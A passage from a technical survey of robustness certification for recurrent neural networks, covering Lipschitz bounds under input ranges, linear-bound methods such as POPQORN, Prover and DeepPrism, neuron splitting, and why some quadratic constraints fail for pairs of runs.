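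The formulas for $m_i$ and $w_i$ give a rough test that needs no solver. The upper slope of neuron $i$ falls only if $|m_i| > w_i$, which means that its pre-activation interval excludes zero. The lower slope rises noticeably only if $|m_i| + w_i$ is below about 2. If most neurons meet neither condition, the program's slope limits barely change and there is little point in solving it again.

Wide networks are likely to fail this test. Suppose a neuron receives the states of 32 neurons, each with a weight of 0.159. This row of $W_h$ has a norm of 0.9, which is compatible with the stability condition $\|W_h\| < 1$. But if each state can be anywhere between −1 and 1, their contributions can add up to $32 \times 0.159 \approx 5.1$ in either direction. The lower slope is then about 0.00015, and only a bias larger than 5.1 could push the upper slope below 1. With equal weights and a fixed row norm,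 this range grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Kuang and colleagues make the general point that methods that propagate ranges through a network become uninformative on large domains, and the complete normalised input range is a large domain.

The range should therefore help most in the following cases:

- The inputs stay in a narrow or off-centre part of the normalised range, as in a plant that runs near one operating point.
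- Many neurons have biases that are large compared with their incoming weights, and those neurons contribute substantially to the global bound.
- Neurons cancel each other and their pre-activations stay within about ±1.
- The initial state has a narrow range too, or only predictions several steps after the start matter.

A known input range should help little if a wide network receives inputs from the whole range around zero. This is a deduction from the slope formulas and from networks with one or two neurons, and it still needs testing on trained recurrent networks. The tank experiment covers only one type of network and one range. A simple follow-up would be to keep the same 100 networks, shrink the input box or move it off-centre, and record how the bound changes.

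### Inputs that cannot be negative

Many physical inputs, such as the inflow to a tank, can't be negative. If the data are normalised so that zero inflow becomes −1, the box [−1, 1] already includes this constraint. If only a lower limit is known, the calculation still works with an infinite upper limit. The lower slopes are then zero, but the upper slopes can still fall. In the running example with $b = 0.5$, the condition $x_t \ge 0$ reduces the long-sequence bound from 0.833 to 0.170, even though the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

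The sign of the input is harder to use in a Lipschitz proof. The proof subtracts one run of the network from another, and the difference between two non-negative inputs can be positive or negative, so the sign information is lost. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* avoids the subtraction by comparing every input in a ball with one fixed reference input. Its optimization program for networks with one hidden layer includes the signals themselves, not just their differences, so it can use the fact that a ReLU output is never negative and never below its pre-activation. The paper notes that similar constraints have proved useful for analyzing the stability of recurrent ReLU networks.

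The same program takes the input region into account directly. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, it adds the term

$$\tau\,(\varepsilon^2 - \|x - x_0\|^2), \qquad \tau \ge 0,$$

which is non-negative for every input in the ball. This is the S-procedure again, with the region as one more constraint. The matrix needs an extra row for the constant terms, which brings the biases into the program. A box could enter in the same way, with a term such as $(x_j + 1)(1 - x_j)$ for an input in [−1, 1]. In RNN-SDP, by contrast, the range acts only through slope limits computed beforehand. The two methods also measure different things, since the ReLU program bounds the size of the output change within the ball and not its ratio to the input change.

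### Inputs that change slowly or depend on one another

Hamelbeck and Schiffer use the same box at every time step, but their calculation also works with a different box for each step, so a designer can use a rate limit on the input. Suppose the running example has $b = 0$, the latest input was 0.8, and the input can change by at most 0.02 per step. After five steps it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. With $h_0$ anywhere in [−1, 1], using these growing boxes lowers the five-step bound from 0.853 to 0.347. The fixed box [−1, 1] does not lower the bound for this network.

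A rate limit on the inputs lowers the bound only by keeping the network away from the steep part of tanh. It doesn't restrict the shape of small disturbances. If the undisturbed input changes more slowly than the limit allows, a sufficiently small disturbance can still jump from one step to the next.

A restriction on the sensor error itself does rule out some disturbances. If a sensor has an unknown but constant offset $d$, then $d$ replaces every input difference in the program, so the bound no longer has to cover errors that vary from step to step.

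Inputs sometimes limit one another. For example, two pumps may each deliver up to 1 unit, but their supply line may carry only 1 unit in total. If a neuron adds the two inflows, a box allows a pre-activation of 2, while the true maximum is 1. Using the true maximum raises the lower slope from 0.07 to 0.42. Hamelbeck and Schiffer already define the pre-activation limits as the minimum and maximum of a linear function, so adding linear constraints on the inputs turns each calculation into a small linear program that standard solvers handle quickly.

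### Initial states in a known set

The initial box [−1, 1] is cautious because it is valid for any $h_0$ the controller supplies. If the controller takes $h_0$ from a copy of the network that has been running on permitted inputs, the same interval calculation gives a narrower box. In the running example with $b = 1.5$, the state lies between 0.929 and 0.993 after three steps from any start in [−1, 1]. The range [0.9, 1] in the last column of the earlier table is therefore realistic for such a controller, and it lowers the one-step bound from 0.907 to 0.114.

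If $h_0$ comes from a separate estimator, the set must contain both the estimate and the true state. If $h_0$ is known exactly, the difference in $h_0$ between the two runs is zero, so the corresponding rows and columns can be deleted from the matrix.

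## Certificates for the neighbourhood of one input sequence, 2018 to 2026

The input box in the previous section covers every sequence in the normalised range. A certificate can instead cover only the sequences close to one the sensors have just measured. This is often enough, because the true inputs lie within the sensor error of the measured ones.

In the running example, $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t)$, the range [−1, 1] doesn't lower the bound. But if the input stays at 1 for a long time, the state settles at 0.82, where tanh has slope 0.33. With every input within 0.05 of 1, no slope exceeds 0.347, and the long-sequence constant is 0.18 instead of 0.833. Around the all-zero sequence the constant stays at 0.833, so the improvement depends on the sequence.

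### Local Lipschitz constants

A local constant holds only within some distance $R$ of the input, and this limits the certificate it can give. For a classifier that picks class $y$ at input $x$, let $L_j$ be the constant of the score difference $f_y - f_j$ within that distance. The prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}\Big\}.$$

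A larger $R$ raises the limit on the certified radius, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant. Suppose an alarm goes off when the output of the running example falls below 0.7. The output is 0.82, so the margin is 0.12. With $R = 0.05$, the margin divided by the constant is 0.66, but the certified radius is only 0.05 because it cannot exceed $R$. The certified radius is largest when this quotient equals $R$, at about 0.41, where the constant is 0.29. The global constant certifies a radius of only 0.14.

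*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) computes such constants for feedforward networks by bounding every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It obtains slope ranges from pre-activation ranges, as in the previous section, and multiplies slopes and weights backwards from the output.

Doing this one layer at a time gives loose bounds. For example, two active ReLU neurons might carry the same input, with weights 1 and −1, into a later neuron whose slope lies between 0.4 and 1. Separate bounds for the two paths allow a derivative of up to $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. But an active ReLU has slope exactly 1, so the two neurons can be merged into the weights, which then cancel to give a derivative of 0. RecurJac merges neurons in this way wherever it can. It also fixes an uncertain slope if the sign of the neuron's effect is known, because the extreme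 value then occurs at a known end of the slope interval. The algorithm then applies the same steps to the shallower network that remains.

Zhang and colleagues report local constants up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from Fast-Lip, the best earlier algorithm without this recursion. For a network with $H$ layers, their computation takes at most $H$ times as long as Fast-Lip's. They note that Fast-Lip certifies useful radii only for networks with fewer than four layers. An unrolled recurrent network exceeds that depth after a few steps, so the recursion would matter even more for recurrent networks.

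*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara et al., 2023) gives a semidefinite program that computes a bound for a ball of inputs, and a test that can show the bound is exact. The dual program sometimes yields an input in the ball. If the output change at that input equals the bound, no smaller bound is possible. RNN-SDP has no such test, so judging its bounds requires a separate search.

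Both methods were developed for feedforward networks. Either could in principle handle an unrolled recurrent network, with the extra inputs entering at later layers, but neither paper presents this as its subject. For recurrent networks, the interval-gradient method of Guo and colleagues gives certified local constants on small input boxes. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's extension of RNN-SDP would also give these, since it accepts any box, but they tested it only on the full normalised range.

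### A line above and a line below each activation

If only one neighbourhood matters, one can also bound the output directly, without a Lipschitz constant. The standard technique encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the neuron's pre-activation range. For tanh on [−1, 1], the closest pair of parallel lines is $0.816\,v \pm 0.055$.

To find an upper bound on one output $y_N = w^\top h_N$, start at the last step. Where a state has a positive coefficient, replace its activation with the upper line, and where the coefficient is negative, use the lower line. Let $g_N$ be the vector of coefficients after multiplication by the slopes of the chosen lines. Then

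$$y_N \le g_N^\top\,(W_h h_{N-1} + W_x x_N + b) + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $h_{N-1}$ with coefficients $W_h^\top g_N$, so the same replacement works for step $N-1$, and so on back to the start. The result is

$$y_N \le c_0^\top h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t^\top W_x\,x_t + \text{constant},$$

where $c_0$ holds the coefficients that remain on the initial state. If each $x_t$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a measured value $\bar x_t$ in the Euclidean norm, the largest possible value of its term is $g_t^\top W_x \bar x_t + \varepsilon\,\|W_x^\top g_t\|$. Swapping the lines gives a lower bound. A classifier's prediction is safe if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others.

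The lines require pre-activation ranges, which the method computes beforehand in the same way, one step at a time. Unlike plain interval arithmetic, it can detect that two neurons move together. In the network where both neurons receive $k(h_1 - h_2) + x$, each state lies between $s v - c$ and $s v + c$, with the same $v$ for both. Their difference is therefore at most $2c$, and the next pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon + 2kc$ of zero. For $k = 0.45$ and inputs between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the ranges settle at these values:

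| Input range | True pre-activation range | With lines | With intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.1001 | ±0.55 |
| ±0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.509 | ±1.27 |
| ±1 | ±1 | ±1.06 | ±1.86 |

This also affects how to interpret the 1.1% result, because Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute their slope limits with intervals. For this network and inputs in [−1, 1], ranges computed from lines would lower the long-sequence RNN-SDP bound by 7%, to 1.041, compared with 2.2% for intervals. Some of the gain missing from the tank experiment may have been lost in the interval calculation. Testing this would only require computing the ranges differently before solving the same semidefinite program.

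In most networks the errors don't cancel so neatly. Each step adds the gap between its two lines, and the recurrent weights carry earlier gaps forward. Wider ranges also force the lines further apart, which widens the ranges at the next step.

### POPQORN

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to apply this technique to recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. Its certificates assume a separate limit on the error in each step's input, as a sensor data sheet gives. The lines depend on $\varepsilon$, so the method finds the largest certifiable radius by binary search.

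They trained classifiers on MNIST with each image cut into 4, 7 or 14 pieces, which the network reads in order. They then attacked the same networks. The attack radius is the largest change to any piece in a successful attack, so it limits the true safe radius from above. The average Euclidean radii per piece were:

| Network | Steps | Certified | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
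| Standard, 64 neurons | 4 | 0.249 | 1.707 | 6.9 |
| Standard, 64 neurons | 7 | 0.111 | 1.145 | 10.3 |
| Standard, 64 neurons | 14 | 0.053 | 0.928 | 17.6 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 4 | 0.232 | 1.332 | 5.7 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 7 | 0.140 | 1.073 | 7.7 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 14 | 0.059 | 0.909 | 15.3 |

The pieces get smaller as their number grows, so it is fairer to compare lengths by the radius for the whole image, which is $\sqrt N$ times larger. By this measure, the standard network's attack radius stays between 3.0 and 3.5, while its certified radius falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The attacks therefore give no evidence that the longer networks are more fragile, and the certificates probably shrink because error accumulates in the bounds.

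Ko and colleagues also adapted the uncertified CLEVER estimate to recurrent networks. For the standard network with 14 steps, it gave a radius of 0.69, much closer to the attack's 0.93. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 images took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

The method can also certify robustness to a disturbance at a single step. On handwriting recorded as a sequence of pen movements, later movements usually had larger certified radii, which Ko and colleagues attribute to those movements having less influence on the overall shape. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on images but attribute it to looseness in the bound, because the approximation error from an early step passes through all the later ones. Certified radii alone aren't enough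 to tell these explanations apart. Attacking each step separately would help, because the radius found by an attack doesn't depend on how loose the bound is.

### Planes for the products in an LSTM

An LSTM multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh, so the method must bound the surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ with planes above and below it instead of lines. The surface is twisted, and no pair of planes can follow it closely on a large region. For $x$ and $y$ in [−1, 1], its heights at one pair of opposite corners are 0.557 and −0.205. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so any upper plane is at least 0.176 high there. By the same argument, the other two corners mean that any lower plane is at −0.176 or below at the centre. The gap there is therefore at least 0.352, although the surface passes through zero. On a region ten times narrower in each direction,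 the minimum gap falls to 0.005, about 70 times less, so the relaxation of an LSTM can be much tighter on small neighbourhoods.

POPQORN finds the planes by running gradient descent separately for every product, which is slow. Ryou and colleagues' method, Prover, samples 100 points of the surface and solves a small linear program for the plane that stays below the sampled points and as close to them as possible. The plane might still rise above the surface between those points, so Prover finds the largest violation by checking the points where the derivatives vanish and the region's boundary, then shifts the plane down by that amount.

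The paper's example fails this check. It gives $0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01$ as a lower plane for $x$ in [0.4, 1.6] and $y$ in [−0.79, 0.62], but at $x = 1.6$, $y = -0.79$ the plane has height −0.29, which is above the surface at −0.55. The general procedure is sound, so this looks like an error in the example only.

The plane closest to one surface isn't always the best choice for the whole network. The refined version of Prover computes five lower and five upper planes for each product, one pair from the whole region and four from triangular parts of it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the certified margin between the classes. For this to work, each plane must hold on the whole region, not only on the part used to compute it.

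For a disturbance in the first of seven steps, the simple version took 65 seconds per image, the refined version 348 and POPQORN 2,160. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii, though the comparison used only ten images. In a further test, every pixel could change by 0.01, and the percentages refer to 100 correctly classified images:

| Steps | LSTM layers | Certified, one plane | Certified, combined planes | Time per image, combined |
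|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Choosing planes by their effect on the final margin helps most in networks with several layers. Longer sequences remain difficult. Even with combined planes, results fall by 28 percentage points when the sequence length increases from four steps to seven.

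Ryou and colleagues were also the first to certify realistic speech classifiers. On a task with 35 possible words, the refined version certified 75% of recordings against disturbances of −110 decibels and 46% at −100. At −100 decibels, the disturbance is a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak amplitude, less than one step of ordinary 16-bit audio, so these certificates cover rounding errors but not background noise.

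*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepPrism, which instead chooses the upper and lower planes to minimise a weighted sum of the gap between them at the centre and the tilt of both planes. The volume of the solid between the planes equals the area of its base times this gap. DeepPrism measures the tilt of each plane by how far its corners lie above or below its centre.

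Lin and colleagues compute the two planes jointly and criticise Prover for computing them independently. Solving for each plane separately would give the same result, because Lin and colleagues' objective is a sum of one part for each plane and no constraint links the two. As they note, Prover's objective also becomes equivalent to the volume when there are many sample points. The improvement must therefore come mainly from penalising tilt and from an objective that doesn't depend on the sample.

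With one plane on each side and pixel changes of up to 0.012, DeepPrism certified 83% of MNIST images for a four-step network with one layer of 32 units, compared with 45% for Prover. DeepPrism took about a fifth longer on this network. With seven steps, DeepPrism certified 53% and Prover 14%. On two speech datasets, DeepPrism's lead was at most three percentage points. When both methods combined several planes, the difference was small on MNIST as well. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the weight adjustment, which they say compensates for weaker individual planes.

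Dividing the region more finely sometimes helps far more. For a two-layer network and pixel changes of 0.02, dividing it into four triangles certified 20% of the images, four rectangles 54%, and sixteen rectangles 64%. For a one-layer network with the same number of units, each of the three divisions certified 23%.

### Splitting the range of selected neurons

Combining planes still leaves each product with one upper and one lower plane. Splitting goes further by proving the claim separately for different parts of a neuron's range. If the proof succeeds for a neuron's positive pre-activations and for its negative ones, the claim holds for all of them.

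For ReLU on [−1, 1], the bounding lines $0.5v$ and $0.5v + 0.5$ are 0.5 apart. Splitting the range at zero makes ReLU linear on each half, which removes the gap. For tanh on the same range, the best parallel bounding lines are 0.109 apart before the split and 0.082 after it, so splitting helps much less.

Splitting $m$ neurons can create $2^m$ cases to prove, and an unrolled network has neurons at every step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split only a few neurons. They rank those whose range contains zero using SHAP, a score for how much each one contributes to the output. Of the five highest-ranked neurons, the method splits the earliest first because a tighter range there also tightens the ranges at later steps. It then recalculates the bounds for both cases. For LSTMs, it searches for the best splitting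 point instead of always using zero.

In the experiments, the baseline was linear bounds from POPQORN. The radius per step rose from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the baseline failed, and refinement then tried to certify the same radius. The networks classified either CIFAR-10 photographs, cut into sequences, or handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. For networks with 32 neurons, refinement succeeded in the following numbers of cases:

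| Data | Steps | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 33 of 47 | 28 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 17 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 24 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 11 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Success here means only that refinement got past the radius at which the baseline first failed. The increments are small, so the gain could be as little as 0.001. Success becomes rarer in longer sequences, where a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error. For LSTMs with seven steps, refinement succeeded for only 8 to 15 of 50 images. It always took longer than the baseline, especially for tanh, whose lines have to be recomputed for every case.

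### One bound for all sequences or one for each

For one neuron, all the bounds can be worked out by hand. The running example again receives inputs near 1, now for 100 steps. Each input may be off by 0.05, and the initial state is known.

| Method | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|
| Global Euclidean constant | 0.417 |
| Global, separate weights for each step | 0.125 |
| Local Euclidean constant | 0.090 |
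| Local, separate weights for each step | 0.0120 |
| Direct range of the output | 0.0116 |

The last value is the true worst case. Restricting the inputs to a neighbourhood and measuring the error step by step each remove a large part of the looseness, and together they remove almost all of it. A Lipschitz method that uses both can therefore come close to the direct range. However, the direct range is exact with one neuron because every input enters the calculation only once, and it generally isn't exact in larger networks.

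A global constant takes one long computation, after which each new sequence needs only a multiplication, whereas the certificates in this section must be computed again for every sequence. The refined version of Prover takes at least 14.5 seconds per sequence, so it would be too slow to certify each prediction in the tank simulation before the next measurement arrives one second later. A direct range applies only to the chosen $\varepsilon$, while a Lipschitz constant gives a proportionally smaller error bound for a smaller disturbance.

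POPQORN's formulas also differ in treating the initial state $h_0$ as fixed, which is natural for a classifier that always starts from zero. For a controller that restarts its model from an estimate, the formulas would have to include a range for $h_0$, both in the pre-activation ranges and in the final bound, where the coefficients $c_0$ of $h_0$ already appear.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on networks that predict tank levels, while POPQORN, Prover, DeepPrism and the splitting method were tested mainly on classifiers. None of these papers compares a global semidefinite bound with linear bounds on the same recurrent network. Lin and Hong compare their splitting method only with POPQORN, so it is unclear whether splitting would add anything to Prover's combined planes or to DeepPrism.

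A useful experiment would compute the global RNN-SDP bound, the same bound on small boxes around many sequences, and the direct output ranges for one trained tanh network. All three should use the same disturbance limits at each step, and a gradient search under those limits would give the lower bound. Repeating this for several box sizes would show how small a neighbourhood must be before a separate certificate for each sequence is worth the computation.

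## Tighter descriptions of repeated activations, 2024 to 2026

RNN-SDP describes each activation separately, with one slope inequality for each neuron and time step. But a recurrent network applies the same activation function at every neuron and time step, so all its pairs of pre-activation and output lie on one curve. In a two-neuron example from 2026, constraints that use this fact lower a gain bound from 14.22 to 1.698. These constraints describe a single run of the network, though, while a Lipschitz bound concerns the difference between two runs, for which most of them do not hold.

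### Linking neurons within one step

Let $v_i$ be the pre-activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i = \varphi(v_i)$ its output, and write $u_i = v_i - w_i$ for the part that the activation removes. If the slopes of $\varphi$ lie in $[0, 1]$, neither $w$ nor $u$ ever decreases as $v$ grows, so sorting the neurons by $w$ also sorts them by $u$. A sum of products is largest when both lists have the same order. Hence

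$$\sum_i w_i u_i \ \ge\ \sum_i w_i u_{\pi(i)}$$

for every reordering $\pi$ of the neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons have pre-activations 2 and 1 and outputs 0 and 1. Then $u = (2, 0)$ and both products $w_i u_i$ are zero, so each neuron satisfies its own constraint $w_i u_i \ge 0$. Swapping the entries of $u$ raises the sum of the products from 0 to 2, so the linked inequality excludes this case. The exclusion is correct because no non-decreasing function maps 2 to 0 and 1 to 1.

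If also $\varphi(0) = 0$, all these inequalities fit into one form,

$$w^\top Q\,(v - w) \ge 0,$$

where $Q$ has no positive entry off its diagonal and no row or column with a negative sum. The diagonal entries are the usual multipliers, one per neuron, and the other entries are the links. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, take this result from a 1971 book by Jan Willems.

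ReLU allows a wider choice of weights because its output $w_i$ and the difference $w_i - v_i$ are never negative, and one of the two is always zero. The products $w_i w_j$, $w_i(w_j - v_j)$ and $(w_i - v_i)(w_j - v_j)$ are therefore non-negative for any two neurons, so the solver can give each of them any non-negative weight, with no condition on row sums. The product $w_i(w_i - v_i)$ is always zero, so its weight can also be negative.

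*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* proves that this family contains both the linked constraints for general slope-restricted activations and the constraints that Fazlyab and colleagues proposed for a single run. The paper also defines a larger family, but its semidefinite program uses the smaller one because checking whether a matrix meets the larger family's defining condition is co-NP-complete.

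### Linking time steps

The function is also the same at every time step. For one neuron that starts with $u_{-1} = 0$, the reordering argument gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} w_t\,(u_t - u_{t-1}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T,$$

because delaying the list of $u$ values by one step is a reordering too. (The delay leaves a gap at the start, and the point $\varphi(0) = 0$ fills it.) Without such links, a proof has to allow an activation that passes its input on in full at one step and blocks the same input at the next.

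A single term of this sum can be negative, so the constraint holds only for the running total. Control theorists call it a dynamic integral quadratic constraint, where "dynamic" refers to a filter that stores the last $N$ values of $v$ and $w$ for the quadratic form to act on. For slope-restricted activations, the links between time steps are called Zames–Falb multipliers. Vahedi Noori and colleagues extend earlier work on a single ReLU to networks with many ReLU neurons.

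The constraint enters the dissipation inequality as one more non-negative term. With $n$ neurons, the stored values add $2nN$ components to the state, and the storage function depends on them too. A longer filter can't make the best bound worse, because the solver can give zero weight to the oldest values.

### The two-neuron example

The test network has inputs $x_1, x_2$, and its output is the first neuron's output $w_1$. Each neuron receives its own input and slowly fading sums of past outputs:

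$$\begin{aligned} v_1(t) &= x_1(t) - 0.13\sum_{k\ge1} 0.98^{k-1} w_1(t-k) + 0.21\sum_{k\ge1} 0.92^{k-1} w_2(t-k),\\ v_2(t) &= x_2(t) - 0.30\sum_{k\ge1} 0.97^{k-1} w_1(t-k) - 0.10\sum_{k\ge1} 0.91^{k-1} w_2(t-k). \end{aligned}$$

Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared dynamic constraints with an older technique that they had used for ReLU networks in 2024. It combines $N+1$ consecutive steps into one block and links only the steps inside a block, whereas the filter links each step to the $N$ before it. The table gives the bounds on the gain:

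| Activation | Links | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any with slopes in [0, 1] | Filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Any with slopes in [0, 1] | Blocks | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| ReLU | Filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU | Blocks | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |

One stored step removes most of the looseness, and the filter gives much tighter bounds than blocks of the same length. It also takes little time here, since the slowest of these programs averaged 1.3 seconds.

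The first row stops improving at 1.698 because that is the exact worst case. The identity function $\varphi(v) = v$ also has slopes in $[0, 1]$, and with it the network is linear, so its gain follows from its frequency response. That response peaks at 1.698, for inputs that oscillate with a period of about 17 steps. A bound for all slope-restricted activations can't be lower than that.

For ReLU, the bound of 1.136 is also nearly exact. If the only input is a 1 to the first neuron at the first step, the output is 1 and then zeros. The true gain is therefore at least 1, so the bound is at most 14% too high.

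### Why these are not Lipschitz bounds

All the figures in the table compare a run of the network with the run that stays at zero. In a linear system, this gives the same gain as comparing any two runs, because the difference between two runs is itself a run. Miller (2025), in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, notes that the two gains may differ in a nonlinear system.

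A function of two variables shows how:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2|x_2|).$$

It is a small ReLU network without biases, since $|x_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The second variable can only reduce the output, so $f(x) \le |x_1| \le \|x\|$, with equality at $x = (1, 0)$. So the gain from zero is exactly 1.

The output is 0.8 at $(1,\ 0.1)$ and 0.85 at the nearby input $(1.01,\ 0.08)$. It changes by 0.05 while the input moves by only 0.0224, a ratio of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Wherever $f$ is positive and $x_2$ isn't zero, its gradient is $(1, \pm2)$, with norm $\sqrt5$, so $\sqrt5$ is the Lipschitz constant. Using the gain of 1 as a Lipschitz bound would underestimate the effect of a sensor error by more than half.

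The two-neuron network behaves the same way. If the inputs hold both pre-activations at 1, both ReLUs have slope 1 around this run, so a second run that stays close differs from it exactly as two runs of the linear network would. Over long sequences, the ratio of output change to input change approaches 1.698. The ReLU bounds for $N = 1$, 2 and 3 are 1.554, 1.300 and 1.136, all smaller than the network's true incremental gain.

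They are still correct as gains from zero. Holding both pre-activations at 1 eventually requires inputs of about 4.9 and 12.1. These large inputs count in the denominator when a run is compared with zero, but they cancel when two runs are compared, leaving only the small disturbance.

Biases cause a further problem because a network with them generally doesn't return zero for a zero input, so the zero run may not exist. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* gives this as a reason to study pairs of runs, since biases can shift or remove an equilibrium.

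A certificate for pairs doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. The paper's counterexample is essentially a system that alternates between two updates, $x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t + b$ and $x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + b$. Any two runs approach each other, but for $b = 1$ they end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

### Why links fail for pairs

The coupling error in LipSDP came from applying a link between neurons, which holds within a single run, to the difference between two runs. A link across time fails in the same way. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has pre-activations −1 and then 1 in one run, and −2 and then 0 in another. The differences are $\Delta v = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta w = (0, 1)$, so $\Delta u = (1, 0)$, and the linked sum is

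$$\Delta w_0\,\Delta u_0 + \Delta w_1\,(\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_0) = 0 + 1 \times (0 - 1) = -1.$$

The constraint would require a non-negative number. The slope inequality still holds at each step, since both products $\Delta w_t\,\Delta u_t$ are zero.

Kulkarni and Safonov studied this problem for Popov and Zames–Falb multipliers in *Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers* (2002). A function is positive if the products of its inputs and outputs add up to a non-negative number, and incrementally positive if the same holds for the differences between any two runs. As the title indicates, a multiplier suitable for proving stability need not preserve incremental positivity. Their *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities* (2002) derives the largest class of bounded, time-invariant linear multipliers that preserve ordinary positivity when many neurons share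 one non-decreasing function. Miller also warns that Zames–Falb-type multipliers may produce invalid certificates when the proof concerns pairs of runs.

The constraint $w^\top Q\,(v - w) \ge 0$ can fail for the differences between two runs if $Q$ has any non-zero entry $q$ that links the output of neuron $i$ to another neuron $j$, or to the same neuron at a different step. Suppose ReLU $i$ stays active while its pre-activation changes by $a$, ReLU $j$ stays inactive while its pre-activation changes by $b$, and nothing else changes. With $u = v - w$, the only non-zero differences in $w$ and $u$ are $\Delta w_i = a$ and $\Delta u_j = b$. Then $\Delta w^\top Q\,\Delta u = q\,a\,b$, which is negative when $ab$ and $q$ have opposite signs.

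Every link, however small its weight, therefore fails for some pair. The same holds for tanh, whose slope can get arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The extra ReLU constraints also fail, because the difference between two runs can have either sign.

The argument assumes that the pre-activations can take any values, which may not be true in a particular network. For instance, if two neurons always have equal pre-activations, the link between them is valid for pairs as well. Justifying such a link requires knowing more about the network than that the neurons share an activation function.

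### What remains valid for pairs

The diagonal part of $Q$ is always valid. Gokhale and colleagues state that for any slope-restricted activation, every diagonal matrix of positive weights gives a constraint that holds for all pairs. RNN-SDP uses exactly these constraints. Its slope intervals from known input ranges also remain valid, as long as both runs stay in the range.

A constraint that links neurons still holds for pairs if it holds for every combination of slopes. Such a constraint could reduce the looseness that comes from the relaxation, but not the looseness that comes from slopes that never occur together, because it has to allow those combinations too.

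Another way to keep the links is to put both full runs into the program, not just their difference. Together they form one network with twice as many neurons, all with the same activation, so every constraint for a single run applies. The input and output differences are linear in this network's signals, so the Lipschitz condition stays quadratic. The matrix has about twice as many rows and columns. Vahedi Noori and colleagues don't try this, and it isn't clear how much it would tighten the bound.

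If one of the two runs is a known reference, its values can be constants in the program. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* uses this to apply the full set of ReLU constraints, but its bound doesn't hold for every pair of inputs.

Miller avoids quadratic constraints and uses the inequality $|\Delta w_i| \le |\Delta v_i|$ for each neuron, which also holds for pairs. If all the weights are non-negative, a linear program then bounds the largest output error in terms of the largest input error. For the running example, $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t)$, it looks for the smallest number $p$ with

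$$p \ge 0.8\,p + 0.5,$$

which is 2.5. For the sensor with errors of at most 0.01 per step and a known initial state, this gives the true worst case found earlier, 0.025.

Miller's example is a population model with five age groups and a nonlinear term whose slope is at most 0.05. The bound on the gain is 5.07, so disturbances of up to 0.1 can eventually move the last group by at most 0.51 from its steady value of 0.82. In 20 simulations, the population stayed within these limits once the effect of the starting values had faded. When the maximum slope is 0.125, the program finds no finite bound.

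### Deep networks inside a feedback loop

When a deep feedforward network controls a physical system, its output changes the system's state, which is fed back to the network at the next step. This loop is a recurrent network in which every update passes through all the layers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (September 2026) computes bounds on the incremental gain of such loops. It uses only diagonal multipliers for the activations, so the bounds are valid for pairs of inputs.

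The loop may also contain an uncertain component, such as an actuator whose strength varies. The paper describes this component with a dynamic constraint and requires from the outset that the constraint hold for differences between runs. A Lipschitz proof can therefore use filters with memory, but deriving such a constraint from a shared activation function fails.

One large semidefinite program can cover the physical system and all the layers together, but its matrix has a row for every neuron. The small-gain test avoids this by using only the network's Lipschitz constant, but it loses information about direction. Take the loop

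$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t - \tanh(x_t),$$

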